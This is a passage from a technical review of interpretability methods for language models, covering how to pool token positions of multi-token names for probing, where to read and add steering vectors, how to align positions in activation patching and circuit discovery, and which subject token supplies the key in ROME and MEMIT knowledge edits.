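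Names differ from generated text in ways that matter for pooling. Each generated token can add something new, such as a recalled fact or another detail of the scene, but the last token's representation in a name often already contains most of what the earlier tokens would add. The end of a name is also a natural place to read it, whereas the 128th generated token is just where the researchers stopped, often mid-sentence.

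The prompt tokens are a better comparison for names, because the model reads them instead of writing them. Averaging these tokens worked no better than using the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. In a related test, the researchers compared each caption's ten nearest neighbors with those of its image. The mean over the caption gave a slightly larger overlap than its last token (7.8% against 6.2%), but a clustering test slightly favored the last token. These results give no general reason to prefer the mean for text that a model reads.

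Even for generated text, the benefit of averaging depends on what the text contains. When Qwen3-14B processed text written by a weaker model, OLMo3-7B-Think, averaging over more tokens first raised the score and then lowered it. Wang and colleagues suggest that later tokens conflicted with information in Qwen. In one case, OLMo's text placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Canada.

### A nearly perfect probe and a wrong answer

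When a probe on averaged states finds the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, the information may still have reached the position where the model answers, as a study of counting shows.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B short passages with questions such as "How many cats are in the passage?" Garcia averaged the hidden states at all the tokens that mention the entity and trained a linear regression to predict the count. At the best layer, the regression explained 99.7% of the variation in the counts ($R^2 = 0.997$). With random labels, $R^2$ was about zero, so the probe hadn't just memorized the examples. But when the model had to choose among the digits 1 to 9 at the last token of the prompt, it was right 13.7% of the time, slightly above the 11% expected from guessing.

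The count was also present at the last token. A probe there reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.99 from layer 2 onward, and rounding its predictions at layer 2 gave the correct count in 96% of cases. The model failed because the count was encoded in a form that its output matrix did not convert into the right digit. The probe's direction was nearly orthogonal to the output directions of the digits, with an average cosine of no more than 0.032 at any layer, not much above the 0.013 for random directions.

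Two interventions support this explanation. Retraining only the nine rows of the output matrix that produce the digits raised accuracy to 60.7% when the model had to choose a digit, but accuracy in free generation was still 0% because other tokens ranked above the digits. Adjusting the attention weights with a small add-on raised accuracy in free generation to 83% on a mix of counting and addition tasks. The failure also depends on the format, since the original model correctly answered 88.7% of more natural counting questions in chat format.

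Garcia also had to find the mentions before averaging their states, which did part of the counting task for the probe but not for the model. No position in the model holds this mean, and the model could use something like it only if attention combined the same tokens. A probe on the mean therefore shows what the selected positions contain together. To explain a wrong answer, a researcher also has to probe the position that produces the answer and test which directions affect the output there.

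### Controls for a fair comparison

None of these studies compares the three conventions for names in ordinary left-to-right text with all the necessary controls. The most important control is to keep test names out of the training set. If different sentences about the Eiffel Tower appear in both sets, the probe can learn that this name goes with France without finding a general direction for France. Ács and colleagues avoided this problem by never using the same target word in training and testing. For names, it may also be necessary to keep first names and surnames from appearing in both sets, because a probe that has learned that "Kowalski" is usually Polish can classify a new name with that surname.

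Li and Subramani measured this problem by giving every word form a random label and training the same kind of probe on these labels. They call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{random labels}}$$

One study used the last token of each word in 25 models. In the early layers, linear probes identified a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", with 80–100% accuracy, but selectivity was close to zero, so the probes could have learned each word separately. For grammatical features such as tense, accuracy was similarly high and selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6, which is much better evidence that the probes found a general pattern. The researchers acknowledge that the last token may not be the best choice for every model.

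A probe on the last token can also score well because of that token's identity. It can classify "Willis Tower" as a building from "Tower" alone, so its success doesn't show that the model combined the name's parts. One solution is to test names that share a last token but differ in the attribute, such as "Eiffel Tower" and "Willis Tower", which are in different countries. Another is to train a baseline probe on the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them. Each convention needs its own baseline, because the mean of the embeddings contains parts of the name that the last embedding lacks. Such baselines can be strong. Shani and colleagues found that input embeddings alone scored about 0.45 for agreement with human categories, compared with about 0.55 at each model's best layer.

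Researchers should report results separately for names with different numbers of tokens. One-token names give the same vector under all three conventions, so including them makes the conventions look more alike than they are for longer names. The number of tokens can also help a probe predict the answer, for example when the probe predicts nationality and the tokenizer splits Polish names into more tokens than English ones. A baseline that receives only the number of tokens would detect this. A probe on the mean may pick up the number of tokens especially easily, because averaging more vectors tends to change the magnitude of the result.

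Punctuation at the end of a name can affect the last-token vector more than the mean. If the span for "Washington, D.C." includes the final period, the last-token vector may come from the period instead of a letter, whereas the period is only one of several tokens in the mean. Some tokenizers also merge a closing quotation mark or comma with other characters. The rule for where a name ends must therefore be the same for all conventions, and the test is worth repeating without names that end in punctuation.

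Researchers should choose the layer separately for each convention, since the best layer for the last token may be a poor one for the mean. They need to choose it using a validation set of names in neither the training nor the test set. Otherwise, picking the best of 32 layers will inflate the probe's score, especially compared with a baseline that has only one layer.

The probe also needs separate training for each convention. Sadeghi and Becker estimated a new direction for mean pooling, but their main test of max pooling reused the direction from the last token. They point out that this direction may not suit earlier tokens, whose hidden states have different averages and vary in different ways. Poor results with a reused direction therefore don't show that the earlier tokens lack the information.

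## Steering and patching: which positions to read and change

Steering requires a researcher to choose both where to compute the vector and where to add it, whereas training a probe requires only one choice of token position. Papers often call both steering choices "the token position", which makes it hard to tell which one produced a result. Positions are also hard to choose when patching copies states between names with different numbers of tokens, because there is no obvious way to pair the tokens.

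### Two choices in one method

The usual steering vector is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on a set of texts $P$ that show a concept and a set $N$ that don't, takes the hidden state at position $r(x)$ of each text $x$, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v^\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h^\ell_{r(x)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h^\ell_{r(x)}(x)$$

During generation, the researcher adds this vector with strength $\alpha$ at a set of positions $S$:

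$$h_i^\ell \leftarrow h_i^\ell + \alpha v^\ell \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

The reading position $r(x)$ does not have to be among the steered positions $S$. A vector from one position can still be meaningful at others. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) compared its vectors with the hidden states of individual tokens. The hidden states for "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal vector, while those for a phrase about hacking a friend's account pointed the other way.

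*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) tested separately which positions to read and which to change. Averaging over all tokens produced a better vector for representing a language than using the last token, which is often punctuation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding the vector at the worked examples in the prompt worked best on average, but the best position varied by language.

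### Reading from neighboring tokens

The reading position can matter a great deal, even among neighboring tokens. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) varied only this position in Llama-3.1-8B. Their prompts asked for the model's thoughts on a general statement, and half began with a prefix that activated a concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which open the assistant's turn in the chat format. The researchers computed a vector from one of these tokens at a time and always added it at every position. The table shows the percentage of the 512 concepts, from five classes, that they steered successfully.

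| Token used | Fears | Love of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| End marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Newline | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

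The causal mask can't explain these differences, because all four tokens come after the prefix and the statement. This is another case where information is available to a position but isn't represented there in a useful form. No single token is best for every class.

For the last row, Davarmanesh and colleagues chose a token separately at each layer, taking the one that attends most to the prefix:

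$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{x}\; \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A^\ell_{t,j}(x)$$

Here $A^\ell_{t,j}(x)$ is the attention from token $t$ to token $j$ in prompt $x$. Using the best fixed token for each class would give most of this method's gain over the best single token, raising the average from 61.3% to 73.5%. The remaining gain is almost entirely in the expert concepts.

Results like these don't transfer directly to other models, because chat formats add different numbers of tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that this difference can change the best position for computing a vector. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) keeps positions comparable across prompts of different lengths by numbering the tokens after the user's text from last to first.

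### PoolBench

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of reading positions. It tests 19 pooling rules, which turn the hidden states of a passage into one vector, on 17 concepts, including academic tone, toxicity, hedging and planning. The benchmark is built from 37,693 passages of real text and covers Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The main ranking always uses the difference of means as the direction and one layer per model, and it scores each rule by how well the pooled vectors separate passages with the concept from those without it. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over concepts and models, for 11 of the rules.

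| Pooling rule | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.7799 |
| Selected attention heads | 0.7727 |
| Attention-weighted mean | 0.7702 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.7700 |
| Mean of each word's final subword | 0.7688 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.7659 |
| One random token | 0.7649 |
| Last token | 0.7640 |
| Highest value in each dimension | 0.7475 |
| Mean of tokens in named entities | 0.7377 |
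| First token | 0.5018 |

The best rule divides the passage into four segments, averages each one, and then averages the four results. Agarwal correctly reports that it ranks significantly above the last token. Their average ranks are 4.70 and 13.12, and the gap of 8.42 exceeds the benchmark's critical distance of 8.07. The plain mean, at 6.97, is not significantly ahead of the last token.

It is unclear why the best rule beats the plain mean. For a 400-token passage, the four segments have equal lengths, so the two rules give the same vector. When the length isn't divisible by four, the last segment is slightly shorter and its tokens count a little more, but in a passage of at least 300 tokens this changes a token's weight by about 3% at most. The rules differ noticeably only for short passages, which two of the 17 concepts have. Two of the rules are also defined as taking the same first-position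 vector, yet one scores 0.5018 and the other 0.6633. The code may therefore not match the published definitions everywhere.

Results also vary widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 in every model. But in Llama the overall gap is only 0.003, so the last token must have done better on the other eleven, by about 0.02 on average.

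The five hardest concepts had AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.41, which are too far below 0.5 to be random variation. Agarwal describes these scores as close to chance and attributes them to a limit of the representations, but a missing signal should give 0.5. All five concepts use pairs in which the negative passage is an edited copy of the positive one. If one passage is in the training data and the other is in the test data, the direction has learned to associate their shared content with the wrong label, which would push the AUROC below 0.5. Keeping each pair together when splitting the data would show whether this is the cause.

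### What PoolBench implies for names

Of the two rules that seem relevant to names, one averages only the tokens inside named entities and came 16th out of 19. A passage's academic tone comes from its general style rather than the people and places it mentions, so this low ranking doesn't show that the tokens of a name represent the entity badly.

The other rule, which averages only the final subword of each word, did almost as well as the mean of all tokens. This is weak support for the view that models combine a word's pieces at its last token, because most English words are single tokens and so the two averages share most of their positions.

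The "first token" in PoolBench is a special marker that precedes every passage. It contains no information about the text, so its score near 0.5 is not evidence about the first token of a name.

PoolBench is only indirect evidence about names, mainly because its passages are long. Most have 300 to 500 tokens, apart from short ones for toxicity and deference. One random token did as well as the last one, which suggests that these concepts are readable almost anywhere in a long passage. In a three-token name, however, the first token is processed without the rest of the name, and facts about the entity are mostly found at the end.

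### How the direction is built

Agarwal also compared four ways to compute a direction, averaging the scores over all pooling rules. The difference of means scored 0.7373, logistic regression 0.7313, principal component analysis 0.7057 and a method called RepE 0.5908. The gap of 0.15 between the difference of means and RepE is about nine times the gap between the best pooling rule and the last token. Agarwal concludes that how the direction is computed matters more than the pooling rule.

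This comparison depends on which methods it includes. It compares the gap between the best and worst constructions with the gap between the best pooling rule and a common default. The best and worst pooling rules differ by 0.28, while the two best constructions differ by only 0.006. The figures do support the claim that switching from RepE to the difference of means helps far more than switching from the last token to the mean.

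PoolBench also tested whether directions that detect a concept well can steer the model toward it. A classifier counted how many tokens expressed the concept in text generated with and without steering. Most changes were within 0.05 of zero, and the pooling rules differed by only 0.005 to 0.015, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The rule based on selected attention heads came second for detection, but its steering effect was near or below zero in Llama and Gemma. The plain mean was more consistent across both tests. So a researcher can't use detection scores to choose a reading position for steering.

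### When a good probe steers badly

Sadeghi and Becker studied the same gap between detection and steering in more detail, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They kept the reading and steering positions fixed and varied only the direction.

The best direction for reading a concept can be a poor one for steering. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $x$ and $y$. The concept adds 1 to $x$, and both numbers contain the same random noise. The score $x - y$ cancels the noise and detects the concept perfectly, but adding the vector $(1, -1)$ to the state also lowers $y$, which the concept doesn't change. The difference of means between states with and without the concept is $(1, 0)$. This direction is a noisier probe, but adding it to the state changes only $x$, as the concept does.

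Their series of directions runs between these two extremes. To compare the directions fairly, they measured how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences:

$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $N$ here is the set of neutral sentences. They compared all directions at the same value of $K$, so that no direction could score better just by disturbing the model more.

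The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60–0.89. For truthfulness, the probe with the usual amount of correction steered 21–64% as strongly as the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two was 27–56% stronger. Much of that advantage disappeared when the same kind of text was used to compute the direction and to steer, so it may not apply more generally.

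Their comparison of layers shows the same gap. For Llama, the table lists the best probe's AUROC and the steering effect of the difference of means.

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness, AUROC | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, AUROC | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

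The steering columns use different units, so they can't be compared with each other, and the permitted side effect varied somewhat by layer. Still, the probe detected truthfulness almost equally well at all four layers, while steering had almost no effect by layer 28. This may explain part of PoolBench's weak steering results, since PoolBench chose its Llama layer, 31, by detection score.

In a separate experiment, Sadeghi and Becker computed a direction for "unknown" from questions about people, places and films, reading the last token of the prompt. Steering toward it raised the models' refusal rate by 18–44 percentage points on questions they had answered wrongly and inconsistently, but by only 2–5 points on questions where they kept giving the same wrong answer. A random direction with the same side effect raised refusals on the inconsistent questions by 1–9 points. Steering hardly ever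 led a model to the correct answer, so it changed whether the model answered rather than what it could recall.

### Last token, maximum and mean

An appendix to the same paper compares reading a text at its last token to two alternatives, max pooling and mean pooling. Max pooling reuses the last token's direction, while mean pooling has its own. The pooling covers the answer's tokens for truthfulness and the whole review's tokens for sentiment. The appendix marks the differences that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

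| Concept | Model | Last token, AUROC | Maximum minus last | Mean minus last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.957 | −0.051* | −0.016* |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.957 | −0.092* | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.969 | −0.101* | −0.013* |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.983 | −0.043* | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.968 | −0.078* | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.982 | −0.054* | +0.009 |

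In one study, the last token was never significantly worse than the alternatives, whereas PoolBench ranks it below the mean. These results conflict less than they seem to, because both studies found a slight advantage for the mean on concepts spread over a whole text, such as sentiment. The last token's clear advantage was on truthfulness, which PoolBench doesn't include.

The texts also end differently. A TruthfulQA answer is a short, complete claim, so its last token is the first position where the model can evaluate the whole claim. PoolBench cuts its passages to a fixed range of lengths, so the last token may just be where the passage was cut. A name is more like a TruthfulQA answer, because its last token completes it.

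The studies also compute directions differently, which could matter. Sadeghi and Becker correct for variation between texts, including much of the variation specific to the last token. PoolBench's main ranking uses the uncorrected difference of means, but averaging over hundreds of tokens also removes some of this variation. Trying both kinds of direction on both sets of texts would test this explanation.

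### Where to add the vector

The strength of a steering vector means little unless we know which positions it is added to. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 100 concepts from the last prompt token and added them at four sets of positions. They looked for the lowest strength at which most outputs became incoherent.

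| Steered positions | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Steering could be 10 to 16 times stronger at the last prompt token than across the whole prompt before it damaged the output. Comparing the two at the same strength would therefore be misleading, because a strength that barely changes the output at one token can ruin it when applied to all of them. Steering every generated token was no more harmful than steering one prompt token, though the reason is less clear. Steering all prompt tokens may do more harm because it also changes the first position, which GPT models depend on heavily, as Geva and colleagues found when they blocked attention to it. Gao and colleagues also limited the outputs to 32 tokens, so damage that builds up over a long answer wouldn't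 appear.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether steering needs to continue during generation. They started steering at the last prompt token and either stopped after one or five tokens or continued until the end of generation. They tested two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three tasks concerned safety, sentiment and politeness, and two concerned the format of the final answer to a math problem.

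Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout generation and did less damage to the model's general abilities, though steering throughout sometimes gave stronger control. Steering a single token could even affect the format of an answer that came after long reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect lasts. The altered hidden state may keep influencing later tokens through attention, or the model may just continue the text it has begun. In one example, steering a single token made the model start with "Sorry", which naturally leads to a refusal.

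The layer where a steering vector is added determines which positions it can affect. A vector added after the last layer can change only the next token, because no attention layers remain to carry its effect to later positions. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which trained steering vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, last-layer vectors mainly raised the probability of opening words such as "To" or "Step". Putting the word in the prompt reproduced much of the improvement. In one model, the prompt word worked better than the vector, possibly because the vector also disturbed later steps.

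### Steering one token of a name or all of them

Few, if any, experiments seem to directly compare steering one token of a name with steering its whole span. The experiments above steer at parts of the prompt or the output, not at names. Ferrando and colleagues changed known-entity features at only the last token of a name, which altered later attention, but they didn't repeat this over the whole span.

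A formula from Zhu and Zhu gives a rough idea of what to expect. An attention head's output is a weighted average of vectors it computes from the tokens it reads. Let $a_i$ be its attention weight for token $i$. If the researcher adds $\lambda v$ at every token in a set $S$, the change in the output is proportional to $\lambda \sum_{i \in S} a_i$. Adding $\beta v$ at a single token $j$ gives a change proportional to $\beta a_j$. The two are equal when

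$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

This is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In a test on OLMo 3 7B that matched one steered token to 128, this value of $\beta$ gave the smallest error of the strengths tried.

Suppose a head gives "New" a weight of 0.02, "York" 0.03 and "City" 0.15. To match the effect of steering all three tokens with strength $\lambda$, a researcher would need a strength of about $1.3\lambda$ at "City" alone but $10\lambda$ at "New" alone. If later tokens attend mainly to a name's last token, steering that token alone should do nearly as well as steering the whole span. Steering the whole span should help more when heads also attend to the earlier tokens.

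The formula covers only what one head reads at one layer. A change at "New" in an early layer can also spread to "York" and "City" in later ones. A change in the upper layers may come too late, because attention has already copied the relevant information from the name to the end of the prompt.

A direct test would use names of two or more tokens and compare adding a direction, say from one country to another, at the first token, the last token or the whole span. The strength used for each option would have to be chosen so that all three have the same side effect on unrelated text. The test should also score the full answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) suggests using an answer's first token as a stand-in, such as "Par" for "Paris", but leaves systematic tests with longer answers to future work.

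### Patching between "Paris" and "New York City"

Patching requires pairing token positions across two prompts. In "People in Paris pay in" and "People in New York City pay in", "Paris" might be one token and "New York City" three. Pairing positions by counting from the left would then match "Paris" with "New" and "pay" with "York". Researchers commonly avoid this mismatch in four ways, each of which can bias the result.

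Patching only the last token of each name pairs "Paris" with "City". This works well when "Paris" is the target, because its only position receives a state that can represent all of New York City. When "New York City" is the target, "New" and "York" are left unchanged. Later tokens can still attend to them, and if the patch is in an early layer, attention will also bring their content back into the patched position. A model that still answers "dollars" therefore doesn't show that the state from "Paris" lacked the information. As a result, the method tends to underestimate how much a name matters when the target spans several tokens.

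Right alignment pairs the last tokens of the two names, then the tokens before them, until the shorter name runs out. If one name is the single token "Paris", this is the same as patching the last token. With "Los Angeles" as the source and "New York City" as the target, "Angeles" replaces "City", "Los" replaces "York", and "New" stays, which leaves a mixture that no real prompt would produce. With "New York City" as the source, the state at "New" is lost. This matters most in early layers, before the content of "New" has reached "York" and "City". Right alignment therefore tends to miss information specific to the beginning of the longer name. The alignment should also stay within the name, because extending it to the rest of the prompt would pair "York" with the "in" before "Paris".

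Patching a whole span avoids mixing states from two names, but the target name needs at least as many token positions as the source name. A researcher can add placeholder tokens to the shorter name, though this shifts all the later words to new positions. They can also compress the longer name into one vector, but must then choose again between the last token's state and the mean. Whole-span patching also changes more positions for longer names, so their effects may look larger for that reason alone. In the earliest layers, patching the whole span is almost the same as replacing the name in the text, so a strong effect there is expected and doesn't show which token matters.

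Keeping only pairs of names with the same number of tokens, as Zhang and Nanda do, gives every token a counterpart without changing the prompt, but it makes the sample unrepresentative. If 30% of names have one token, 40% have two and 30% have three, only 34% of random pairs match. Few names match a long name in length, so common names that the model handles well will be overrepresented. Which pairs match also depends on the tokenizer, which makes models harder to compare. Even in matched pairs, tokens in the same position can have different roles, since the second token may be a surname in one name and the middle of a first name in another.

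| Method | Main bias |
|---|---|
| Last token only | Misses the effect of earlier tokens, especially when the target name is longer |
| Aligning from the right | Creates mixed names and loses the start of the longer one |
| Whole spans | Gives longer names a larger intervention and may move later words |
| Equal lengths only | Favors short, common names, and the selection depends on the tokenizer |

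Running a patch in both directions is an easy check on the first two methods. If patching "New York City" into the "Paris" prompt changes the answer, but patching "Paris" into the "New York City" prompt does not, the leftover tokens may be the reason. Causal tracing needs no pairing, but it can't show what happens when the model receives a different entity.

### Grouping tokens into roles

Unequal lengths are also a problem for circuit discovery, the search for the smallest set of connections in a model that can carry out a task. Automatic methods usually add up a connection's importance over all token positions, so they can handle names of different lengths but lose information about position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, showed that this distorts the results and proposed grouping tokens by their role instead.

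Testing every connection with a separate patch would take too long, so they estimate the effects. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$g(u,v) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the normal run, $z_u^*$ is its output with a different input, and $\nabla_v M$ describes how the answer score $M$ responds to small changes in the input of $v$. Their version keeps a separate estimate for each position and also covers connections between positions, which run through attention.

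Adding up these estimates across tokens can go wrong in two ways. If a connection has an effect of +100 at one token and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the method discards it. A connection with a small effect at many tokens can also outrank one with a large effect at a single token. Haklay and colleagues measured both problems in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something. Ignoring cancellation changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, while using a different sample of the data changed 3.9%. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

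A schema divides prompts of different lengths into spans with the same roles in the same order, so that they can be combined. For example, the subject is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to" and the two words "Black Plague" in another prompt. The importance of a connection between two roles is the summed importance of all the token-level connections between them, averaged over the prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema, and it does better when given information about which tokens affect the answer most.

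The method was tested on GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B with three tasks, by measuring how often a circuit alone predicts the same token as the full model. Circuits with separate positions reached high agreement at much smaller sizes than circuits without them. When GPT-2 continued a date range with a later year, the circuits with separate positions matched the agreement of those without, using orders of magnitude fewer connections. All the prompts in that test had the same length, so the gain came from separating the positions and not from the schema. On prompts of varying length, the automatic schemas did about as well as human-written ones.

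The names and professions in these tasks were single tokens, so the experiments don't show how well the method handles a name like "New York City". Treating the whole name as one role could bring back the original problem on a smaller scale, because effects at "New" and "City" can still cancel in the sum. Longer names also contribute more terms, since a three-token name and a two-token name can have six token-level connections for every one between two single-token names.

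In the date task, the human schema and the better automatic one split the first year into its first two and last two digits. Another automatic schema treated all four digits as one span, and its circuits were less faithful at small sizes. A single role for a whole name could similarly hide which of its tokens the model uses. Giving the last token its own role is safer when the model may use a name's tokens differently.

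## Knowledge editing: which subject token supplies the key

An edit to a model's weights stays in effect for every text the model processes afterwards, so ROME and related methods use the key to tie the edit to its subject. Without that link, a new fact about the Eiffel Tower could change what the model writes about the Colosseum.

### How ROME changes a fact

An MLP in these models has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ROME changes only the second matrix, $W$, in a single layer. The key $k$ is the input to $W$, and the value is the output $Wk$, which the MLP adds to the hidden state. Suppose we want to edit the model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

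To get the key, ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averages the inputs to $W$ at the name's last token:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here $s$ is the subject, $x_j$ is a random text of 2 to 10 tokens, and $k(\cdot)$ is the input to $W$ at the last token. Averaging helps because the hidden state at the end of a name also depends on the text before it.

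ROME finds the value by gradient descent. It keeps the weights fixed and optimizes the MLP output at the same token to make "Rome" likely. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.

The last step joins the key $k_*$ and the new value $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

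The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. The update is rank-one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector. It guarantees that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ while changing the estimated existing contents of $W$ as little as possible.

Suppose keys and values have two numbers each, $W$ is the identity matrix, and $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so the first number tends to be larger in ordinary text. The key for the Eiffel Tower is $(2, 1)$ and the new value is $(0, 3)$. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (0.5, 1)$, its product with $k_*$ is 2, and the update is

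$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5 & -1\\0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Other keys receive a fraction of the same change. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, call this fraction the trigger strength:

$$\alpha(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

| Key | Output before | Output after | Trigger strength |
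|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the Eiffel Tower | (2, 1) | (0, 3) | 100% |
| (2, 0), another subject | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 50% |
| (1, 0), another subject | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 25% |

Without $C$, the second key would receive 80% of the change, because it shares the large first number with the Eiffel Tower's key. Real keys have thousands of numbers and are much easier to separate. In an 8-billion-parameter model, Guo and colleagues measured an average trigger strength of about 0.61 on paraphrased questions about the edited fact and 0.03 on prompts about other subjects.

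*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false facts made for testing edits. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answer should not have changed, the old answer was still more likely in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also made the new answer more likely in nearly every edited prompt, but it lowered the figure for related subjects to 40.4%.

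MEMIT, the successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads each edit over several layers. It still takes its keys from the last subject token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes how it divides the work. MEMIT first finds the change $\delta$ that the hidden state needs after the last edited layer, $L$. It then updates the layers in order, and layer $\ell$ contributes

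$$\frac{\delta^{(\ell)}}{L - \ell + 1}$$

where $\delta^{(\ell)}$ is the part of the change still missing. If MEMIT edits layers 4 to 7, layer 4 supplies a quarter of the change, layer 5 a third of what remains, layer 6 half of the rest, and layer 7 whatever is left. Each layer therefore contributes about a quarter. MEMIT recomputes the keys after every update, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

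### Moving the key in left-to-right models

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* has the most complete test of key positions in one model. It ran ROME at each combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization to paraphrases peaked at layer 18. Edits at earlier and later tokens had poor generalization, poor specificity or both.

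The causal mask prevents the key at "Space" in "Space Needle" from depending on later tokens, so an edit that uses this key would also affect "Space Jam" if the preceding text is the same. A key from a token after the subject can also depend on the wording of the question, so an edit that uses it may fail on a paraphrase.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* repeated the comparison with MEMIT in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The last subject token worked best, the first was fairly effective, and success dropped sharply for tokens after the subject. The first token's success may be misleading. Benchmarks usually check for side effects on subjects that share the old answer, such as other landmarks in Paris, and these rarely begin with the same token as the edited name. To detect whether an edit to "Space Needle" could also change "Space Jam", a benchmark would need pairs of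 subjects with the same first token.

Using a mean key may not weaken the edit. Suppose a name has three tokens whose keys are equally long and unrelated, as measured with $C^{-1}$. If $k_*$ is their average, both the numerator and the denominator of the trigger strength shrink to a third, so the edit fires at full strength on all three tokens. Under these assumptions, averaging also makes the edit fire at full strength on the "Space" of "Space Jam". Real keys within a name overlap, and those at later tokens depend on the earlier ones, so the effect in a real model may be smaller.

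In *Everything Is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) took the key from the last token of the question instead of the last subject token. The representation at this position can contain information from the whole subject and question, but both editors did much worse with it. The table shows accuracy in percent on KEBench, a benchmark of edited facts.

| Method | Question wording | Last subject token | Last question token |
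|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Original | 77.9 | 44.1 |
| ROME | Paraphrased | 68.4 | 23.6 |
| MEMIT | Original | 74.8 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | Paraphrased | 64.3 | 27.1 |

ROME also kept a larger share of its accuracy on paraphrased questions with the subject key (88%) than with a key from the end of the question (54%). This fits the idea that a key from the end of the question is tied to the question's wording.

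However, Deng and colleagues designed their own method, UnKE, to edit at the end of the question. It finds a new hidden state for the last question token after layer 7, then uses gradient descent to train that whole layer, including its attention, to produce the state. Other terms in the objective keep the states at earlier question tokens and in ordinary text unchanged. Because UnKE works very well on long answers, the results for ROME and MEMIT show only that this position is a poor match for a small update to early MLPs.

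### When the subject is the first token of the input

ROME can ruin a model with a single edit. *The Fall of ROME* (2024) traced the problem to a mismatch between the published formula and the code. The formula uses the averaged key everywhere, but the code also used the key of the bare prompt, without a random text before it. With $\bar{k}$ for the averaged key and $k_u$ for the key without a prefix, the denominator becomes

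$$(C^{-1}\bar{k})^\top k_u$$

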